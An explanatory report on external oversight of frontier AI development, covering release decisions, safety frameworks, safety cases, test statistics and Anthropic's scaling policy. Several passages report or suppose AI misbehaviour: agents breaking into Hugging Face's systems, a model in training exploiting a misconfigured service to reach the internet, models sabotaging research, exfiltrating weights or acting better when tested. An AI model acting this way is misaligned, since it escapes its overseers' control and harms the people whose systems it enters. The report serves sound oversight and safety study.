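# External oversight of frontier AI training and release: frameworks, reviewers and safety standards

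## What a release decision is and who makes it today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developer, the company that trains it, makes the release decision, which is whether people outside the company may use the model. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what it will do about them and who inside the company decides. A framework usually contains a release standard, the conditions a model must meet before the developer releases it. In most cases the same company writes the standard, tests the model against it and announces the result.

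Releasing a model involves a series of decisions. A developer plans the model, trains it, lets its own staff use it, opens it to a few chosen outsiders and then offers it to everyone. The developer can hold the model back at each of these steps. In the second half of 2026, two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, between them held models back at every step, so those months are a useful guide to who makes each decision.

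### From planning to general release

The developer's first decision, made before the model exists, is when and under what conditions to begin pretraining, the long opening phase in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the delay. He said the company wanted better alignment (a model that behaves as its developer intends) and tighter protection of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that in effect are the model. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is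 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Training and release delays are easily confused. Anthropic delayed both the public release of its latest model and the pretraining of its next one, by separate decisions and for different reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported the six weeks as a delay to the release, but in Amodei's own paragraph they refer to the pretraining.

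Once training is under way, the developer has to decide whether to let it continue. After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks, often with tools that let it run code. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused this kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On-call staff make smaller decisions of the same kind. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI has since proposed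 a stricter rule that no frontier run of reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A developer also saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testers can examine a checkpoint before training ends. A thief can also run a stolen one, so OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched in September 2026.

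The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own employees start using the model in their work, often well before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. The separation makes sense because staff can now connect the model to the wider internet, the company's messages and code, and its internal infrastructure, according to the summary in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra underwent what the company called a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use, which means that staff do not get access to a model that fails. Anthropic restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research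 on later ones.

Limited access means a few outsiders get the model first, or get parts of it that others don't. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities and, as Fortune (2026) reported, declined to name the organisations. It said it would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". So the company chose the testers and would also judge when the trial had succeeded.

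General release opens a model to ordinary customers. Astra reached this stage on 3 September 2026, but its strongest cyber abilities stayed in limited access, so a single model can be in both stages at once. That autumn, Anthropic held new frontier models back from general release entirely because it had found that its misuse classifiers, which screen a model's traffic for dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for models that strong.

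The developers made all of these decisions themselves. The White House learned of the Astra delay because OpenAI "voluntarily informed" it, in the words of an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Developers also control the assessments behind the decisions. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body for frontier safety, describes a typical process in which the developer's internal teams assess first what a model can do and then whether the protections suffice. Developers "may" bring in outside assessors at either step, with the timing and depth they think most useful.

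Under this arrangement, the company that decides whether to delay also bears the losses from a delay, which puts it under pressure not to. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market eleven days before his essay appeared. The delays of 2026 can be read as proof that the arrangement works, since two companies accepted real losses without anyone forcing them. A developer under that kind of pressure may still decide well, but an outsider who sees only the announcement has no good way to tell.

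### Thresholds and safeguards

The two main ideas in frameworks are capability thresholds and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger protection or a halt, and a safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that researches frontier model safety, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

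OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a threshold for rating a model Critical in cybersecurity. The model must be able either to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts tested the Astra model against a hardened web browser, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

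The level determines when safeguards are required. At OpenAI's lower level, High, the company requires the main safeguards to be in place before it deploys the model, and appropriate security during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards against the dangerous ability during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

Refusal is one example of a safeguard. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, and in its tests with jailbreaks (prompts built to trick a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but roughly one request in twelve still got past this layer. As further layers, OpenAI runs classifiers and watches accounts for signs of abuse. Whether the layers together are enough is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the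 risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself judged that they did.

### Why the risk starts before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains how frontier models can cause harm before release. Someone may steal the weights and use the model without restrictions. Employees may misuse a powerful model that the public doesn't know exists. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while staff are using it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. Testing just before launch makes sense for products such as cars and medical devices, where the person most at risk is the buyer, but a frontier model may by then have been in internal use for months, which is too late to prevent any of these harms.

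Withdrawing a model from customers or staff ends the risks of that use. Training is harder to reverse, because the weights remain and could be stolen even if the developer never trains the model further. METR regards tests before launch as probably necessary, but also asks for forecasts of what a model will be able to do, tests for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, and better security early on.

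When METR published this argument in January 2025, it was mostly reasoning about what could happen. Two incidents have since borne out the part about unintended behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later said it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. If that is right (it is the company's own view, formed in hindsight), the protection already existed at public release, the one stage a launch rule would have covered. Then on 20 September, IT之家 reported, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. No release was pending in either case. METR's arguments about theft and misuse by insiders are not weak, but they still rest on reasoning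 rather than on incidents.

The internal stage may also include the strongest models. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models at leading companies are far more capable than anything the public can use, and that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have asked whether their employers can safely release them. This account is second-hand, and outsiders can't check it, which is part of the difficulty with a rule that begins at launch.

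Controlling models before launch has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. METR acknowledges that openness about unreleased models can conflict with security, since secrecy gives some protection against theft. These drawbacks are reasons to design early checks carefully, but they don't justify a rule that covers only the launch.

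### How companies came to publish frameworks

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. In a statement on safety testing from the UK-hosted summit at Bletchley Park that November, governments recognised their growing role in seeing that frontier models are externally evaluated. Four major developers agreed at the summit to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

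Sixteen companies then made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, Google and China's Zhipu.ai. METR counts four more that have joined since, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes additions in February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If it could not, the company promised, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

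The promises on outside evaluation are much softer. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments, again as appropriate. The last of the eight paragraphs commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsider takes part.

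Not all of the original sixteen signatories followed through. METR's December 2025 list of twelve frameworks includes none from six of them: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments on the day they were announced and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

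### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

"External oversight" can mean that a tester gets a week's access to a finished product, or that an official can forbid a launch. Five questions help distinguish these arrangements from one another.

1. Who writes the standard? Under the Seoul commitments the developer does, with whatever advice it finds appropriate. A legislature or a standards body could do it instead, or could set a minimum that the developer's own text has to meet.

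2. Who checks whether the model or the company meets it? The checker may be the developer's own staff, a firm the developer has picked, or a public authority. The depth of the check varies as well. Some outsiders run tests of their own, while others do what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, which means going over the developer's assessments to see whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

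3. What may the checker see? Someone who has only the public version of a model can't observe how it behaves without its filters or how it changed during training. The agreements that OpenAI announced with four outside organisations in November 2026 go a good deal deeper. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, the assessors receive checkpoints, source code and training data where their evaluation needs them, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

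4. What may the checker publish? The Seoul text lets companies withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Somebody has to apply that test. If the developer applies it, an unwelcome finding may never leave the building.

5. Who can stop a training run or a release? These are two powers, and a body may hold the second without the first, in which case it arrives after much of the danger that METR describes. A checker may also hold neither and still matter, if it can tell the public what it found. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, determine when a pause is warranted, and Johnson reports that he prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a developer that wants to resume then has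 a reason to build safer technology.

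## What a framework covering training and deployment would contain

An outside reviewer needs a standard to check against, and for a frontier model that standard must also cover the months before launch. Combined, the published proposals give a framework of fourteen parts. The closest to a template is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice. METR does not claim that following it would reduce risk to an acceptable level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

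### Scope, risk models and thresholds

The scope defines which models and uses the framework governs. Under METR's example text, the developer starts assessing risk when pretraining starts and continues throughout the model's life. A scope that begins at launch leaves all internal use unexamined. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrow scope. It applies to models the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The scope should also include uses the developer never intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

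A risk model describes how an ability turns into harm: who acts, what they need, which steps they take and where a safeguard could interrupt them. The four risks that METR's text always covers are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. Stelling and colleagues also want a process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Without a risk model, testers tend to measure whatever is easy. A high score on a virology quiz, for instance, doesn't show whether a novice could grow a pathogen with the model's help.

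Thresholds work best in pairs. In the scheme Stelling and colleagues use, if a measure of the model's danger reaches a set level, a measure of the developer's control must reach a matching one. Both levels should follow from a stated risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm the developer will accept. A tester can check METR's example threshold for cyberattacks, which is a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If the threshold is only "severe risk", the developer can decide what counts as severe after seeing the results. Some companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry loosen its standards together.

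A threshold can be easy to measure but miss important capabilities. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on capability, with each company proving that its safeguards suffice before its models cross one. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, they would base the limits largely on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step.

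### Controls before release

The framework should fix in advance when the developer tests a model during training. METR's text calls for light tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubles, after each later phase of training, and before new teams or tools get access to the model. A full assessment comes before the model goes on the market. Without a fixed schedule, the first serious measurement may come when the model is finished and customers are waiting. Testers must also try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is.

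Conditions for internal deployment specify which staff may use the model, with which tools, under what monitoring and after which tests. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to outside users. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Developers increasingly use these models to automate AI research. Without such conditions, a model with a hidden fault could help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows that the original model exists.

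The developer must secure the weights even earlier. In METR's example, it must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing them before it develops a model that reaches the cyber threshold. This standard is security level 3 from RAND, a research organisation. If someone steals the weights, none of the developer's safeguards against misuse apply to the stolen copy. METR exempts models weaker than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little from them.

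The developer has to say in advance which safeguards it will use, and then show that they work. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards later, which gives outsiders nothing to assess before the danger arrives. OpenAI has tested whether one of its safeguards works. It replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions, with new monitoring switched on. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. This evidence is useful, but it covers only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

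### The release decision and its aftermath

A release decision needs a named decision-maker, a written standard and a record of the reasons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish a register of decisions covering every release. Without a record, nobody can later tell whether a model met the standard or somebody waived it.

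Monitoring after release is necessary because a model can become more dangerous without changing. Users find new ways to prompt it, and other companies connect it to new tools. METR's text requires a fresh assessment of the developer's most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Through incident reporting, developers share what monitoring finds with people outside the company. METR would set reporting deadlines based on how serious the incident is. If developers keep incidents to themselves, others are likely to repeat them, and a reviewer may approve a safeguard that has already failed.

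Employees are often the first to see that something is wrong. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that a company's risk report include interviews with relevant staff. These interviews are worth little if staff can lose their jobs for answering honestly. Stelling and colleagues include risk culture in their criteria, and METR's text has a section on promoting a healthy one, but companies also need rules to back up good intentions. Workable rules would give staff a confidential route to the board and to the outside reviewers, forbid retaliation, and keep gagging clauses out of employment contracts.

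Outside review can examine the model, the systems around it or the people who govern it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these levels and finds that developers mostly commission checks of the model and of some security controls. These checks provide little evidence of whether anyone would act on a warning. Under METR's text, outside evaluators get the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards.

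A framework needs to specify who can order a halt, what triggers it, and what conditions must be met before work restarts. Without restart conditions, the company can end a pause whenever it likes. Stelling and colleagues want developers to commit to pausing development or deployment whenever control falls short of the required level. Most existing frameworks say only that the company "may consider" such steps, or use similar phrases, which are hard to enforce because the company can comply without halting. It is also often unclear who has a veto.

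Finally, the framework needs rules for how it can be changed. METR's text calls for a review at least once a year and a public log of changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without such a log outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. I would add a rule that no developer may loosen a threshold while a model's assessment against it is pending.

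A company that owns the text of its framework can always rewrite it, which is a reason to have someone else set at least a minimum standard. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would matter a good deal, because most of the framework's fourteen parts depend on someone judging whether the evidence is good enough.

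### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to organise that judgement, and it has three parts. The claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "people without expert training cannot use this model to break into a hospital's network". The evidence is a set of results, such as a test in which a filter blocked all 300 harmful requests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, in this case that the requests resembled what real attackers would try and that the model released to customers will have the same filter.

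Some safety cases lack an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published template for frontier AI that rests the claim "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence. A reader of such a case can see the test results but not why they are enough to establish the claim.

The method entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to other dangerous industries. For AI, Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds:

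- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be able to, but the safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but would not try.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe.

The easiest safety argument to test is that a model is unable to cause serious harm, but developers can no longer make this argument once their models become capable enough. Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to using safety cases in deployment decisions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and wants them for training runs too.

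Feakins and colleagues object that most work on AI safety cases starts too late, because researchers typically write the case for a finished model, to justify deploying it. In aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe to fly rests on decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and the tests before it enters service are only one step. On this view, a developer should start the safety case when it plans training and keep it up to date until it retires the model. This approach fits the argument for early checks much better than writing the safety case just before launch.

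A more serious objection is that a developer can write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe system. In September 2006 a British military Nimrod, an aircraft with a safety case, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts his inquiry's findings. The military had outsourced the case entirely to the original manufacturers, and the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in it. The document concluded that the aircraft was safe even though it left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated. These included the fatal risk, which was fuel leaking near very hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression.

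Redwood Research thinks AI companies would repeat this. Researchers asked to write a safety case have to argue that a model is safe, and the company will want the case to make it look good. The company also probably wouldn't stop if the case failed. Redwood would rather have a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides. Redwood also gives a good counterargument, which is that the burden of proof should fall on the developer. When evidence is scarce, a company's failure to show that a model is safe sounds like a reason to stop, whereas a lack of proof that it is dangerous sounds like permission to go ahead. Redwood accepts the principle but doubts that a badly argued case would make anyone act.

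The usual reply to this objection is adversarial outside review, in which people with no stake in the release try to break the safety case. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review found that audits of military safety cases looked at process rather than substance, so an auditor could confirm that every form was complete without checking the aircraft's pipes. This suggests that reviewers of an AI safety case would need to run their own tests, see the experiments that went badly, talk to staff and publish their disagreements. Redwood asks for most of this, and adds that reviewers should check what the company has redacted. It isn't sure that outsiders would judge better than a company's best safety staff, but argues that the public can more easily notice when a company shuts out a named reviewer than when it picks a compliant internal team.

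Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", and he wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them instead of industry. That advice is hard to apply to AI because a developer both builds and operates the model, so writing the case "in-house" leaves it with the manufacturer, the arrangement he was trying to end. It seems best to have the people who know the model write the case and have others look for flaws in it. There is little evidence on how well this works, though, and *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* notes that very little research has tested whether safety cases improve safety at all, even in the industries that have used them for decades.

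### Making a standard testable

The framework would set standards that a filter can fail, such as "the filter must let through fewer than 1% of harmful requests" rather than "the filter must be robust." Simple arithmetic shows how much testing it takes to support a claim that a filter meets the 1% standard.

If a safeguard fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still believable after such a run, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

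Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that a safeguard's failure rate is below 1%. To support a claim of below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take one expert roughly fifteen years of full-time work at one hour per trial. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, so the safeguard no longer meets the 1% standard.

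A testable standard also has to require developers to report every run of a test, because a developer could otherwise repeat the test and report only the best result. A filter that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the developer runs the whole 300-trial test ten times, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and this assumption can fail in two ways. First, the bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and attackers adapt. They learn from each refusal until they find a trick that works, which they can then reuse and share. A filter that failed on fewer than 1% of test requests may therefore fail on nearly all the requests that matter. Second, test requests often resemble each other. If 300 requests are really 30 tricks with ten rewordings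 each, and the rewordings succeed or fail together, the developer has run closer to 30 trials, and the bound is 10% rather than 1%.

Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date faster than any other kind, because new attack methods keep appearing after testing ends. Test results can also mislead if the model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in use.

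For a safeguard that has to withstand intelligent opponents, it makes more sense to measure the effort needed to break it. The standard might require that ten skilled people, with 20 hours each and full feedback on every attempt, fail to find a trick that works repeatedly. This doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows how much work an attacker could put in without success, which is closer to what the reader needs to know.

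### An invented model, from plan to release

The following example is invented, including the developer (Northgate), the model (Larch) and every result. The framework uses METR's cyber threshold, which a model reaches by solving half of the challenges that take a median expert eight hours.

Northgate starts with a training plan. The company forecasts that Larch may reach the threshold, so its framework requires RAND's level 3 security before training begins. An outside reviewer confirms that the security measures meet that level, and the board's safety committee approves the plan. At this point the safety case is mostly a list of claims that still need evidence.

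During training, Northgate tests Larch each time effective compute doubles. In three successive tests, Larch solves 12%, 24% and 41% of the eight-hour challenges. The framework has a safety margin of ten percentage points, so 41% counts as crossing the threshold. Northgate can no longer argue that Larch is unable to do serious harm, so it has to argue that its safeguards would control Larch. The required security is already in place, so training continues, but without internet access.

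Before staff may use Larch, Northgate has to show that its monitoring misses fewer than 1% of forbidden actions. Testers plant 300 such actions, which the monitoring team has not seen, and the system flags all of them. Fifty engineers get access, but they may not connect Larch to the code that trains other models. Each new tool they want to give Larch requires another review.

Twenty security firms get access next. Their work requires the dangerous ability, so they couldn't do it if a filter blocked that ability. The argument for giving them limited access is that Northgate knows who they are and records what they do. The outside reviewers accept this argument for these twenty firms but say in writing that it would not justify a wider release.

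General release has two conditions. The filter must let through fewer than 1% of harmful requests, and ten outside experts with 20 hours each must fail to find a reusable way around it. The filter blocks all 300 test requests, so Larch meets the first condition. On the fourth day, one of the experts finds a way of wording requests that gets harmful help 46 times out of 50, so Larch fails the second condition and does not qualify for general release. The 300-request result was accurate, but a reviewer who saw only that result would have approved the release.

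Northgate's head of sales points out that a rival has just launched a similar model, but under the framework the safety committee makes the decision, and it cannot waive a condition. The committee refuses the release and records its reasons in the public register. Northgate spends seven weeks building a second filter that checks the model's answers as well as the requests. It then repeats both tests with new requests and different experts, and publishes the results of both rounds. The new filters block all 300 requests, and the experts find no reusable trick in their 200 hours. The committee approves the release on condition that Northgate tests the filters again within six months, or sooner if it gives Larch a new tool.

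## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the outside reviews of its risk reports

The imaginary Northgate had fixed conditions for release and a committee that could not waive them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the real company frameworks, was once closer to that arrangement. Earlier versions matched levels of dangerous ability with lists of safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to go ahead without adequate ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has the company publish an argument about its risks and lets its own executives decide whether the argument is good enough. It therefore matters a lot whether anyone outside the company can test that argument.

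### How the policy works now

The policy has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. "ASL-3" in the table is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards it already uses.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
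|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards: classifiers, vetted access, jailbreak bounties, security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
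| Misaligned models could sabotage an organisation that relies on them heavily | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in risk reports | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Models automate research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves |

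Anthropic counts the automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend suggests that progress will get faster still. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. This is a demanding test because the gains multiply. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a doubled year.

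Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains why the benefits justify that risk. The report covers every model the public can use, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones did. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such an internal model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This partly addresses METR's worry about powerful models the public doesn't know about, although staff may have been using the model for weeks before the analysis is published.

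Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and make the final decision on any development or deployment that depends on it. The officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case rests largely on the claim that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Since April 2026, the trust has also had the power to require an outside review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report.

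The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of safety goals, which the company distinguishes from hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could clearly have missed it, which is a strength, but Anthropic also ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

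### Two promises that Anthropic withdrew

The original policy divided safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised that by the time it developed a model at one level, it would have defined the evaluations for the next. Keeping this promise would prevent Anthropic from fitting the evaluations to a model it had already built.

In version 2.1 of the policy, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to define the next safety level in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels, so the promise added needless complexity. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May, critics objected that it had not first defined ASL-4.

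Anthropic did not break the policy then in force, and version 2.1 had added some thresholds beyond ASL-3. But Anthropic withdrew the promise less than two months before it would have applied, and the change was easy to miss. The current policy's changelog lists the withdrawal, though on its website Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions only the softer promise that replaced the old one, to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

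The other promise, the central one, was to hold back potentially catastrophic models, in training as well as deployment, until Anthropic's safeguards made the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as this commitment, but the company dropped it in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 argued that companies should treat them as "works in progress rather than sacred cows".

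Two narrower promises to delay remain, and both apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its safeguards are weaker than its competitors', provided it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety. These conditions will rarely hold. Amodei himself says the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and the second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model is secretive or careless.

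Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, listed the lost pledge among reasons to doubt Anthropic's intentions. He also complained that it had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on internal deployment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces Amodei's reply and summarises his defence of both changes as a need for flexibility. Amodei also listed costly decisions that he considered good for safety. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards.

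GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The point about honesty is persuasive, but it implies that the old pledge offered little protection. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one because keeping it might become too expensive. Amodei's examples are good evidence that the company sometimes accepts large losses for safety, but outsiders can't tell from them whether it will do so next time, and the pledge was meant to give them that assurance.

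### What METR saw and concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk since October 2025 and accepts no payment for this work. It typically looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's case rather than building its own, which would be a more demanding check.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic had given METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. In February and March 2026, METR reviewed two successive unredacted versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

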